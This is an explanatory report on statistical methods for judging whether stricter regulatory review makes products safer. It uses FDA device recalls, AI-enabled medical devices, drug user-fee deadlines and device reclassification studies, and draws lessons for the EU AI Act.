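Comparing similar products under stricter and lighter rules requires some products of the same kind to have taken each route. Often almost all of them have taken the same one, because the law assigns routes by type of product. In orthopaedics, Dubin and colleagues found 5,375 devices with 510(k) clearance and 24 with premarket approval, and those 24 were probably the most unusual. The AI Act also assigns its rules by type of product. If hiring tools later have more incidents than spam filters, researchers won't be able to tell from that difference whether the Act reduced harm. Statistical adjustment can't solve this, because there are no lightly reviewed hiring tools to compare with.

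Recall rates can differ as much between product types within one route as they do between routes. Among 510(k) devices, companies recalled 16.1% in radiology but only 2.6% in physical medicine. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices, almost identical to the AI figure.

Differences in time on sale can also mislead. AI devices appear to have had about as many recalls as other devices of the same age, even though their overall rate was lower, at 6.3% compared with 10.7% for 510(k) devices in general. Many AI devices were only a year or two old when Lee and colleagues checked. They estimated that 8.2% of AI devices would have had a recall by the five-year mark, compared with 7.4% in the older analysis of 510(k) devices that Kramer and colleagues cite.

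Among devices approved through the strict route, Mooghali and colleagues found serious recalls for 40.0% of those whose makers had to run a further study after approval, and for 22.6% of the rest. The extra studies are unlikely to have caused the faults. The FDA tends to demand them when it has doubts about a device, and they may also reveal faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Few other features of the devices or their trials predicted recalls, which Mooghali and colleagues took as evidence of the limits of premarket evaluation. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the study includes only devices that the FDA approved. If reviewers reject devices with worrying data or ask for more evidence, worrying data will no longer predict much among approved devices. The lack of association could therefore occur whether or not the review was effective.

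### Two studies of nearly the same AI devices

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal routes by comparing products within a single route that had more evidence with those that had less. Two teams did this for AI medical devices, using largely the same FDA list, and reached noticeably different estimates.

Lee and colleagues reported their result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

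odds = p / (1 − p)

An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. For common events, it can be much larger than the ratio of the risks. If 60% of the products in one group and 30% in another are recalled, the risk is twice as high, but the odds ratio is 3.5. For rare events, the two ratios are almost the same.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated a hazard ratio in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, building on data that Windecker and colleagues had collected.

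| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 | 43 |
| Type of model | Whether a device had any recall | Time from authorisation to recall |
| Adjusted for | Type of company, period of clearance, medical specialty | More than 30 factors, including reports of problems after release |
| Less evidence compared with more | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) for no clinical validation | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) for missing study information |

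The raw data in the two studies agree in direction. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). The rate was 7.2% for another 180 devices whose public documents lacked the information. Comparing 7.8% with 2.6% gives a risk ratio of 3.0 and an odds ratio of 3.2, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. The choice between odds and risks therefore explains almost none of the gap, most of which must come from how Ren and colleagues' model changed the raw ratio of about 3.

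The 1.39 applies to devices with missing information, not to those known to have no study. For a typical device known to have no study, Ren and colleagues' model put the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9%, compared with 3.7% for one with a study, a ratio of about 1.3. The two ratios are similar, so the difference in definitions matters little.

#### The choice of model

Lee and colleagues recorded only whether a device was ever recalled. They allowed for age by separating devices cleared from 2020 to 2024 from older ones, so a device with nearly five years on the market was treated as the same age as one with a few months. If devices with clinical studies tended to be newer, they had less time to be recalled, and the odds ratio would be too high. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by modelling the time to recall.

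Their model also used shrinkage, which pulls estimated effects towards zero unless the data strongly support them. This is sensible with more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalls, since some factors would otherwise look important by chance. But shrinkage can also make a real effect look smaller, so a weak result from such a model doesn't show that the effect is weak.

Ren and colleagues described missing study information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard ratio was above 1. The 95% interval includes 1, so their evidence is inconclusive by the standard most medical papers use.

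Hardware probably also accounts for some of the gap. Companies recalled 12.1% of AI products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only products. Hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, so adjusting for it is appropriate, but Lee and colleagues did not. If makers of AI-equipped scanners were less likely to run clinical studies, part of the odds ratio of 2.8 comes from the scanner hardware rather than the lack of studies.

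#### Units sold

Neither team adjusted for how many units of each device were in use. A fault in a program that 2,000 hospitals use is far more likely to be found than the same fault in one that three hospitals use. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices as for the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also sell more units.

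Sales could also distort the estimate for clinical studies. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies and 78% of those from established public companies lacked clinical validation. If widely sold devices also tend to lack studies, some recalls attributed to missing evidence are due to heavier use. Adjusting for whether a company is public removes only part of this distortion, since a small public company may sell far fewer devices than a large private one.

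#### Adjusting for reports after release

Ren and colleagues' most consequential decision was probably to adjust for problems reported after release, including whether each device appeared in MAUDE or in European safety notices and the kind of problem reported. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had a recall.

Reports of device problems may lie on the causal path from a missing study to a recall. Without a study, a maker may overlook a fault that hospitals later report, and then recall the device. Adjusting for the reports means comparing devices that had similar problems, which removes the difference the study made.

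Suppose that 1,000 devices have a clinical study and 1,000 do not. Faults lead to reports about 30 of the devices with a study and 90 of those without. In both groups, companies recall two-thirds of the devices with reports and none of the others, which makes 20 recalls with a study and 60 without. Adjusting for reports compares devices with the same report status, and their recall rates are the same with or without a study. The adjusted estimate would therefore be that the clinical studies had no effect, although they prevented 40 recalls.

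European safety notices are even harder to treat as a cause of recalls, because a notice may be the recall announcement itself. Ren and colleagues' model also treated each report as present from the day the device was authorised, although hospitals could report problems only later, so it used information from the future to explain the time until a recall.

Adjusting for the number of reports partly makes up for the missing sales figures, because widely used devices attract more reports. It therefore removes some bias along with some of the effect, and nobody can tell from the published estimates how much of each. The adjustment is also reasonable for predicting which devices will need a recall, since a regulator watching the market should use every report it has. Ren and colleagues did want to improve surveillance, and their estimate of 1.39 is misleading only if a reader takes it as the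 benefit of requiring a clinical study.

#### What the gap means for a rule

Of the 398 devices with no clinical study or with missing information, 30 had recalls. At the 2.6% rate of devices with a study, about 10 would have, so the raw data suggest that requiring studies could have prevented 20 recalls. With Ren and colleagues' adjusted ratios, the figure is about 8. Lee and colleagues recommend requiring studies that follow patients forward in time, or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies more data. Their case is much stronger if the true figure is 20 than if it is 8.

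Rerunning the time-to-recall model without the reports and with sales figures for each device would probably narrow the range, as would splitting recalls by cause. Companies attributed 109 of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted to diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical study might have caught. They attributed another 27 to physical or biochemical hazards, which a study probably would not have caught. If devices without a study have more recalls of both kinds, they differ in some way other than the missing study. The case for requiring clinical studies becomes much stronger if those devices have more recalls only for diagnostic or measurement errors.

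### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any study that compares products approved under stricter and lighter rules, including future studies of the AI Act.

- Could the products in one group have gone through the other review? If the law or the maker's plans ruled that out, look for a comparison within one type of product.
- How many products were at risk of a recall? A share of all recalls means little without it, and the definition of a single product should be the same in both groups.
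- When did the clock start? It should start at first use anywhere, and both groups should have had the same time for faults to appear.
- How heavily did people use each product? If nobody knows, check whether the group with more recalls also has the larger companies.
- Did the researchers adjust for anything that happened after the review? Complaints, inspections and market share may all be results of the rule.
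- How far is the adjusted estimate from the raw one? A large shift in either direction needs an explanation, and a good paper reports results with and without each disputed adjustment.
- How many events are in the smaller group? Add five to it and recalculate. If the conclusion changes, wait for more data.

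## What faster drug review did to safety

Comparisons between approval routes are misleading when different kinds of products take each route. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying one route before and after its rules change. The longest-studied example is American drug review. In 1992 Congress began funding faster FDA reviews, but it still required companies to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. If slower review makes drugs safer, drugs approved since then should have caused more harm than they would have under slower review.

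### How the User Fee Acts changed review

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA agreed to answer 90% of applications by a deadline in return for company fees. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance over existing treatments, and twelve months for standard drugs. Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months when it renewed the law in 1997. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) reports that the fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. By 2002, fees paid for 47% of the cost of processing drug applications. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so if the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing the money that paid many of its reviewers.

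A reviewer who runs out of time doesn't have to approve a doubtful drug, because the deadline only requires the FDA to answer the application. The FDA can answer with a letter listing what is wrong with it, and the company may then need months to respond. Although the agency generally met its targets, only 14% of the standard drugs that were submitted under the first Act and eventually won approval got it within twelve months.

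The Acts also combined two changes that could affect safety in opposite directions. Deadlines might make reviewers careless, but the fees paid for more reviewers, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, shorter reviews make drugs riskier, while extra staff reduce the risk for a review of any given length. If the two effects cancelled out, drugs would be as safe as before even though haste was harmful, and a country that copied the deadlines without the funding would end up with riskier drugs.

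### Before-and-after comparisons and interrupted time series

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the average outcome before a rule changed from the average afterwards. In Berndt and colleagues' data, the average approval time was 28.2 months for drugs submitted from 1987 until the first Act, and 18.6 months for drugs submitted under it. In this comparison, the whole drop of almost ten months counts as the Act's effect. But approval times had already been falling, from an average of 33.6 months in 1979–86, so part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

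An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the trend before the change and extending it as the counterfactual. Berndt and colleagues fitted one to 662 drugs. Leaving out their adjustments for priority status, type of disease and other factors, their equation for the first Act is

ln(T) = a − 0.017t − 0.081s

Here T is the number of months from application to approval, t counts years from 1979, and s counts years since the Act took effect and is zero before it. The first coefficient means approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year. The second means they fell by almost 8% a year on top of that under the first Act.

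In the full model, the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Without the Acts, the earlier trend would have brought it down to 20.4 months. The Acts therefore account for 6.2 months of the ten-month fall, or about 62%, and the trend accounts for the other 3.8 months.

The share of the fall in approval times credited to the Acts depends on the earlier trend being estimated correctly. Berndt and colleagues also added a measure of whether the FDA had lacked a confirmed commissioner during a drug's review. In three of the four versions, the earlier downward trend disappeared, which would attribute the entire fall to the Acts. They distrusted these results, one of which implied that any vacancy lengthened approval by 48%. That association may well arise because longer reviews have more time to overlap with a vacancy.

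In the equation, approval times jump from 14.8 months in 1997 to 17.6 in 1998, when the second Act began. The jump is probably an artefact, since the equation gives each Act its own slope and doesn't require the two lines to meet.

An interrupted time series also can't separate a law's effects from those of other changes at the same time. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease reach the market on the strength of a substitute outcome such as tumour growth. If drugs approved after 1992 proved riskier, this programme could be the reason. The average number of patients in the trials behind an application also grew, from just over 3,000 at the start of the 1990s to more than 5,000 by 1998–2001, which should have made approved drugs safer regardless of the deadlines' effect.

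### Withdrawals and warnings

The simplest safety studies compare how often drugs from each period later had safety problems. Congress's auditing office, the GAO, counted drugs that left the market for safety reasons, and the FDA replied with its own count. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) also counted new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. It covered 748 new drugs, according to PNHP, a doctors' organisation.

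| Count | Outcome | Approved before the Act | Approved after the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Safety withdrawal | 3.1% (6 of 193) | 3.5% (9 of 259) |
| FDA | Safety withdrawal | about 2.5% | 2.6% |
| *Era of faster FDA drug approval* | New boxed warning or safety withdrawal, within 16 years | 21.2 per 100 | 26.7 per 100 |

Fifteen withdrawals are too few to show much about the Act's effect on safety, even though the GAO's figures look reassuring. The true withdrawal rate after 1992 could have been anywhere from 60% lower to three times higher than before. Detecting even a doubling from 3% to 6% would take about 750 drugs in each group, far more than the FDA approves in a decade. The FDA also objected that the GAO had left out biological drugs and had attributed to the Act some drugs that companies submitted before it began.

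Boxed warnings are common enough to compare, but they depend on the regulator as well as the drug. The rate after 1992 was about a quarter higher, and the whole gap could exist because the FDA had become a quarter more likely to respond to a given danger with a warning. The trade journalist Bryan Koenig reported that Sidney Wolfe, who co-wrote the study, dismissed the idea that quicker responses explained the increase. In the published summary, which is more careful, the researchers say they could not establish causality.

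Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared boxed warnings in the same way and found no statistically significant difference between drugs approved before and after the Act. They also found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to get a warning, so a comparison of periods needs to adjust for early prescriptions. Otherwise, a change in how quickly doctors take up new drugs will look like a change in safety.

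Berndt and colleagues estimated the trend in approval times before 1992, but none of these comparisons does the same for safety. The rise from 21.2 to 26.7 overstates the Act's effect if warnings were already becoming more common, and understates it if they were becoming less common.

### Reports of serious reactions

The FDA's database of adverse reactions, to which doctors and pharmacists report voluntarily, gives researchers more events to analyse. In 2002 the economist Mary Olson used these reports to study new drugs approved from 1990 to 1995. According to Grabowski and Wang's summary, she found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reactions that led to death or a hospital stay. They also mention a small Swedish study, covering 1972 to 1996, with a similar result.

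Grabowski and Wang then examined 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002. They counted serious reports for each drug in its launch year and the two years after. They analyzed the counts with a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary widely between drugs. After adjusting for sales, patients' age and sex, type of drug, novelty and other factors, they found that review time had no statistically significant effect on the number of reports.

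Grabowski and Wang found no statistically significant effect on reports of serious adverse reactions, but their results don't rule out a modest one. Their estimate implies that halving the review time raises such reports by about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% fewer to 19% more. The results for reported deaths were less clear. In one version of the model, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year, compared with an average of ten. They attribute this to a few drugs with extremely long reviews, because the result disappeared when they measured review time on a logarithmic scale or left out drugs submitted before the Act. AstraZeneca, a drug company with an interest in fast approval, partly funded the study, though Grabowski and Wang say they designed and interpreted it independently.

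The length of time a drug had been on sale abroad was a stronger predictor. A drug that reached the US twelve months after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer serious reports a year, against an average of 60, than one launched first in the US. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, confirmed the benefit of foreign experience in drugs approved from 1990 to 2004. But after adjusting for the length of the lag, she found that drugs launched first in the US had roughly 40% fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad.

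These two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Months on sale abroad give regulators and doctors information about a drug, while the choice of where to launch first reflects what the company already knew about it. Olson suggests that companies may take their best applications to the US first. Similarly, high-risk devices that launched first in the US had fewer recalls afterwards than those that launched first abroad. Grabowski and Wang found no significant effect of launching a drug abroad first, but they did not include the length of the lag in the same model, so the benefit of foreign experience and the weaker applications of foreign-first drugs could have cancelled out.

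### Why the results disagree

Olson's 2002 study and Grabowski and Wang's disagree partly because they covered different drugs and used different data. Most of the drugs in Olson's sample were submitted before the Act, and she left out biological drugs. She measured use by retail prescriptions in a single year, which misses much hospital use. Grabowski and Wang used annual sales data for both pharmacies and hospitals. A poor measure of use can distort the result in either direction, because a heavily used drug has more reports of harm even if each dose is equally safe.

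The larger difference is that Grabowski and Wang adjusted for the launch lag, and whether they should have depends on the question. Faster FDA review is one reason drugs now reach Americans earlier relative to other countries. If it removes a twelve-month lag for a drug, Grabowski and Wang's estimate implies about 20 more reported serious reactions to that drug a year among American patients. The coefficient on review time would still be near zero, because the increase would appear in the coefficient on the lag.

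Adjusting for the lag makes sense for studying whether hurried reviewers overlook dangers in the application, but it is a mistake for studying what faster review did to American patients, because it removes one of the ways speed affects them. Some of the harm caused this way would have happened anyway, to patients in whichever country launched the drug first.

Adjusting for boxed warnings on the first label raises a similar problem. Grabowski and Wang did this to separate known risks from surprises, and found that drugs with general boxed warnings had more reactions. But careful review is one way the FDA discovers that a drug needs a warning. If hurried reviewers sometimes miss that need, comparing only drugs with the same label hides the failure.

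Review time is also not random, because the FDA tends to spend longer on drugs that worry it. This makes long reviews look dangerous and hides any benefit of extra scrutiny. Mifeprex, the abortion pill, was approved after 54 months amid political controversy, and had more serious reports per unit sold than any other drug in Grabowski and Wang's later sample. Priority drugs push the estimate the other way, because they get short reviews and, other things equal, had about 2.6 times as many serious reports as standard drugs. An analysis can adjust for priority status but not for reviewers' unrecorded concerns.

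Olson also found in 2008 that the user-fee period itself was not riskier after adjusting for review time. That result alone can't show that the user-fee Acts were safe, because their main purpose was to shorten reviews and her adjustment would remove any risk that came from doing so. Grabowski and Wang also found no added risk, without adjusting for review time. This is better evidence, though their model still adjusted for the launch lag.

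Voluntary reports have flaws that no adjustment removes. Doctors may report more reactions to novel drugs out of curiosity, which would make those drugs look riskier than they are. Doctors also rarely report harms that look like ordinary illness, so all of these studies can miss a danger like that of Vioxx.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for variation in review that depends less on the drug. The FDA's review clock starts when a company submits its application. In *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) explain that reviewers have a strong reason to finish in the last weeks before the deadline and much less reason to hurry afterwards, because a late drug can no longer count towards the target.

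Approvals should therefore bunch just before the deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). For each month of review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that a drug still under review is approved that month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the hazard in month six was eight times that in month four and twelve times that in month eight. Priority drugs submitted before the Act showed no such peak.

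Standard drugs offer an even better check because their deadline changed. When it was twelve months, approvals bunched in month twelve. After it was cut to ten months, the approval hazard in month ten was about 19 times what it had been under the old deadline. It is hard to explain this shift by anything except the deadline.

Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with that of drugs approved at any other time, using 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. The odds that the maker would discontinue a form of the drug, such as one tablet strength, were 1.5 times as high, but this difference was not statistically significant.

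Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when officials and the company settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If they rush, they could leave out a warning that the FDA has to add later. If so, the drug itself may be no worse, and patients are at risk because their doctors lack information.

#### What the deadline design can show

This design estimates what happens when a deadline makes the FDA finish a review somewhat sooner than it otherwise would. It doesn't estimate the effect of the User Fee Acts, because the comparison drugs were also subject to deadlines and fees and benefited from the extra reviewers. If the new staff made every drug safer, the comparison can't detect it. The design also doesn't count what patients gained from earlier access, which Tomas Philipson and colleagues later estimated in years of life.

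Even as a measure of haste, the comparison is vulnerable to selection bias, because the FDA decides which drugs to finish by the deadline. Drugs approved in month four may have the clearest evidence. Drugs approved long after the deadline have often gone back to the company for more data, and may have had their problems fixed. Both patterns would make drugs approved at the deadline look worse even if nobody had rushed. But the FDA might also approve the drugs it is sure of on time and let the doubtful ones run late, which would make haste look safer than it is.

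Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline. They report results that agree with the main ones. The 1997 change allows a sharper test, because standard drugs approved in months eleven and twelve were up against the deadline before the change but not after it. If haste causes the harm, the extra warnings should have moved to months nine and ten along with the approvals. If they stayed in months eleven and twelve, the better explanation would be something about the drugs that take that long.

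#### The dispute over the data

Carpenter first published the safety comparison with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the journal but said the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the result. Carpenter maintained that the conclusion still held.

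Andreas Schick, Michael Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli disputed the larger 2012 study in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that its data contained several clear errors and that it omitted obvious confounding variables. When they cleaned the data and added plausible controls, they found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

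FDA officials also studied more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Of these, 11 later left the market for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings. How close to the deadline the FDA had approved a drug did not predict either outcome. The officials concluded that premarket review may not be able to prevent such problems. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows only that a few easily counted features, such as trial size, did not predict them.

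The officials' study is evidence against a very large effect on boxed warnings. If 10% of other drugs get a new warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 implies about 27% among deadline drugs, and two groups of about 80 drugs each could detect that difference. Detecting a doubling, from 10% to 20%, would take about 200 drugs in each group, so a study of this size could easily miss it. Neither side has enough withdrawals for a reliable estimate. At the GAO's rate of about 3%, Carpenter and colleagues' 337 drugs would include only about ten withdrawals, and an estimate of 6.9 based on so few could shrink a great deal if one or two drugs changed groups.

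The FDA had a reason to defend its reviews, as Carpenter did his published result, but both sides' results are public. Together, the results strongly suggest that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals. It is uncertain whether the deadlines also made the approved drugs less safe, and any such effect is probably smaller than the 2012 odds ratios imply.

### Stronger powers after release

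The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 strengthened oversight after approval by letting the agency order companies to study approved drugs and to change a drug's label if negotiations failed. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, examined whether the FDA then acted sooner against dangerous drugs. They followed 560 drugs, approved from 2001 to 2019, until 2024. Over a median of 12.1 years, 23.2% had at least one safety action (a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication).

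The time to the first safety action was 60% shorter for drugs approved after the FDA Amendments Act (a time ratio of 0.40), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer. This estimate is better described as large and imprecise than as little change, which is how AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* presents it. Among the 91 drugs with an action in their first five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a statistically significant difference.

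That second result can mislead because it leaves out every drug that had no early action. If the FDA began issuing more minor safety communications soon after launch, the median wait among drugs with early actions would fall even if the agency dealt with serious dangers no faster than before. The study also compares two periods without a separate trend for the years before 2007, and Doernberg and colleagues stress that they did not design it to establish causes.

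It also found that drugs whose review lasted more than 400 days had their first safety action much sooner than others, as did drugs for which the FDA had required further studies at approval. As with high-risk devices, the extra scrutiny was probably a response to the danger and not its cause.

These results also complicate the earlier comparisons of boxed warnings. Many drugs approved after 1992 were still on the market when the FDA gained its new powers, so some of their extra warnings may reflect a more vigilant agency. An early warning suggests that premarket reviewers missed something, but it also suggests that post-market oversight is working. To judge both kinds of rule, a researcher needs to record when patients were harmed as well as when the regulator acted.

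### What carries over to AI

AI launches may pile up just before the EU AI Act's compliance date of 2 December 2027, as drug approvals did before review deadlines, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market. Researchers could measure this month by month, as Carpenter and colleagues did for approvals. A drug approved just before a deadline had a hurried review, whereas a hiring tool released just before the compliance date would have no required assessment at all. Providers also have the most to gain by rushing out the systems that would struggle to comply, so a higher harm rate among these late releases would be partly due to selection.

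The main lesson of the User Fee Acts is about officials working to deadlines, so it does not apply where providers assess their own products, as most will under the AI Act. Any haste would come from the provider's own launch schedule, which outsiders usually can't see. A study would need internal records showing when the assessment began, when the company announced a release date, and whether the assessment found problems that the company didn't fix.

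Queues matter where an outside body examines the product, as notified bodies do for many medical devices that contain AI. Waiting for an examiner delays the product without adding scrutiny, though a fault may be found elsewhere in the meantime. More examiners could shorten the wait without shortening the examination, and the User Fee Acts suggest that fees can pay for them. Researchers should therefore record when an examiner starts work as well as when the application was made, because they can't tell from the total time alone whether a faster system became more efficient or less careful.

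A review deadline for AI might also work differently from the FDA's. A drug keeps waiting when the FDA misses a deadline, but under the American framework that the Institute for Security and Technology discusses, a developer could release a model unevaluated if the government's testing office missed its deadline. The office would be most likely to run late on the most complicated models, so comparing evaluated models with those released after a missed deadline would confuse the effect of evaluation with the effect of complexity.

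Safety problems after release would also be harder to count for AI. A new boxed warning on a drug is public and dated, whereas an AI provider can fix a fault in an update without telling anyone, and the product may then have changed so much that its original assessment no longer applies. There are fewer comparable products too. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved over 15 years and still could not settle the dispute about withdrawals, so a study of the few companies that build frontier models would have to rely on outcomes far more common than a withdrawal.

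## Using rule changes as natural experiments: reclassified medical devices

The user-fee deadlines covered every new drug at once, so researchers had no group of drugs still under the old rules. Medical device rules often change for one type of product at a time. In 1994, for example, the FDA announced lighter rules for daily-wear soft contact lenses but kept the strict ones for extended-wear lenses. Economists call this a natural experiment because the regulator changed the rule for some products but not for similar ones.

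### Difference-in-differences

Researchers usually analyse natural experiments with difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in outcomes for a group whose rule changed with the change over the same period for a group whose rule did not. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design of its kind. The table gives injuries per 10,000 uses for two invented types of device.

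| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type that moved to a lighter class | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Type that stayed under the strict rule | 20 | 14 | −6 |

The moved type's injury rate fell by 4, which makes the lighter rule look good. But the other type improved by 6, perhaps because doctors gained practice with both. If the moved type would also have improved by 6, its rate would have dropped from 10 to 4. It dropped only to 6, so the lighter rule caused 2 extra injuries per 10,000 uses:

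(6 − 10) − (14 − 20) = +2

Subtracting twice removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the reclassified device type's lower initial injury rate, and any change that affected both groups equally.

### Parallel trends, anticipation and spillover

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule change. In general, the estimate equals

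effect of the rule + (change the moved type would have had anyway − change in the comparison type)

and parallel trends makes the bracket zero. Suppose that the moved type was an old design with little room for improvement, and would have improved by only 3. The bracket is then −3 − (−6) = 3, so the estimate of +2 hides a true effect of −1. The lighter rule prevented one injury per 10,000 uses, and the study reports that it caused two.

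The groups can differ from the start, because the parallel trends assumption allows selection bias as long as the bias is the same before and after the change (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, 2022). Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this is only a partial test, because nobody can observe the trend the assumption is about. The check is also weak for rare harms, since two series made up mostly of zeros look parallel even if one product is far more dangerous.

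The answer can also depend on whether the researcher compares amounts or percentages. In the table, the comparison type's injuries fell by 30%. A 30% fall would have taken the moved type from 10 to 7. Its actual rate was 6, so by this calculation the lighter rule prevented an injury. Comparing amounts instead makes the same rule look harmful. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) sets out when this problem cannot arise and offers tests for it. The risk is greatest when the groups start at very different levels.

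Difference-in-differences also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the rule has no effect before it starts. Suppose a company that normally submits four devices a year hears that lighter rules are coming and holds two back until they start. It submits two in the last year of the old rule and six in the first year of the new one. A study that compares those years finds an increase of four, though the company developed no extra devices.

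The last assumption is that the rule change has no spillover onto the comparison group. If lens makers respond to the 1994 change by moving engineers from extended-wear to daily-wear lenses, daily-wear patents might rise by five and extended-wear patents fall by five. The estimate would then be ten extra patents, although the total hasn't changed.

### Rules that change at different dates

The FDA reclassified devices in many different years. Researchers used to put all products and years into one regression, which also uses products that changed early as a comparison group for products that changed later. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of sulfa drugs, which treat bacterial infections. One group of states gets the drugs in 1930, and its death rate from influenza and pneumonia then falls by 7.5 per 100,000 each year. Another group gets them in 1940, and its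 rate then falls by 5 per 100,000 each year.

Between 1940 and 1945 the rate falls by 25 among the later adopters and by 37.5 among the earlier ones. Using the earlier adopters as the comparison group gives an effect of +12.5, which wrongly implies that the drugs killed people. The drugs saved lives in both groups, but the comparison fails because the earlier adopters were still improving.

The stacked version avoids this by building a small separate study around each change. Each one contains the product whose rule changed and comparison products whose rules did not change during the study. The researcher then combines all the small studies in one regression:

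outcome = average for that product + average for that year + β × (1 if the product's rule has changed, otherwise 0)

Every small study has its own product and year averages, and β is the effect of the rule change.

Stacking can still go wrong because its most basic version gives different weights to the trends of the changed and unchanged groups. Wing, Freedman and Hollingsworth (2024) showed this in *Stacked Difference-in-Differences* and proposed weights that correct it. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) combines this correction with matching, so that each small study also compares similar products.

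### Rogers's study of reclassified devices

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) applies the stacked method to medical devices. US law sorts device types into three classes. Class III devices need premarket approval, Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, and most Class I devices need no review before sale. The FDA's recall classes are numbered in the opposite order, with Class I the most dangerous. Rogers cites a survey of mostly early-stage companies in which the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for 510(k) clearance.

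Rogers used a record of reclassifications between 1980 and 2015 to study 12 device types, including spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II at scattered dates. The FDA moved about 120 other types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, almost all in two batches in 1996 and 1998.

Rogers left 17 device types out of the main analysis because companies had petitioned for the lighter class. Patents for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, and their long-run increase was more than double that for the other types. A company that asks for lighter rules may already have a product in mind, so including these types would have exaggerated the effect. Reclassifications that the FDA initiated itself were harder to predict. The agency took about ten years to announce the contact lens decision,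 partly because the key evidence was in companies' confidential applications.

Companies could still react in the one or two years between an announcement and the start of the new rules. Rogers therefore counted patents from the announcement and FDA submissions from the date the rules took effect.

Rogers compared each reclassified device type with three groups. The first contained types that the FDA reclassified in the same way only after the study period, and the second contained types with similar medical uses, such as extended-wear lenses as a comparison for daily-wear lenses. The third, preferred group contained the two types whose records over the previous five years were most similar to those of the reclassified type. To limit spillover, Rogers excluded matches that treated the same condition. Because each reclassified type has two matches, the weighting problem that Wing and colleagues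 found should hardly affect this comparison.

The data came from patents, FDA submissions, insurance claims and MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. The table gives the preferred estimates per device type per year.

| | III to II: average before | III to II: estimated effect | II to I: average before | II to I: estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6* | 16.5 | +10.4 |
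| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0* | not available | not available |
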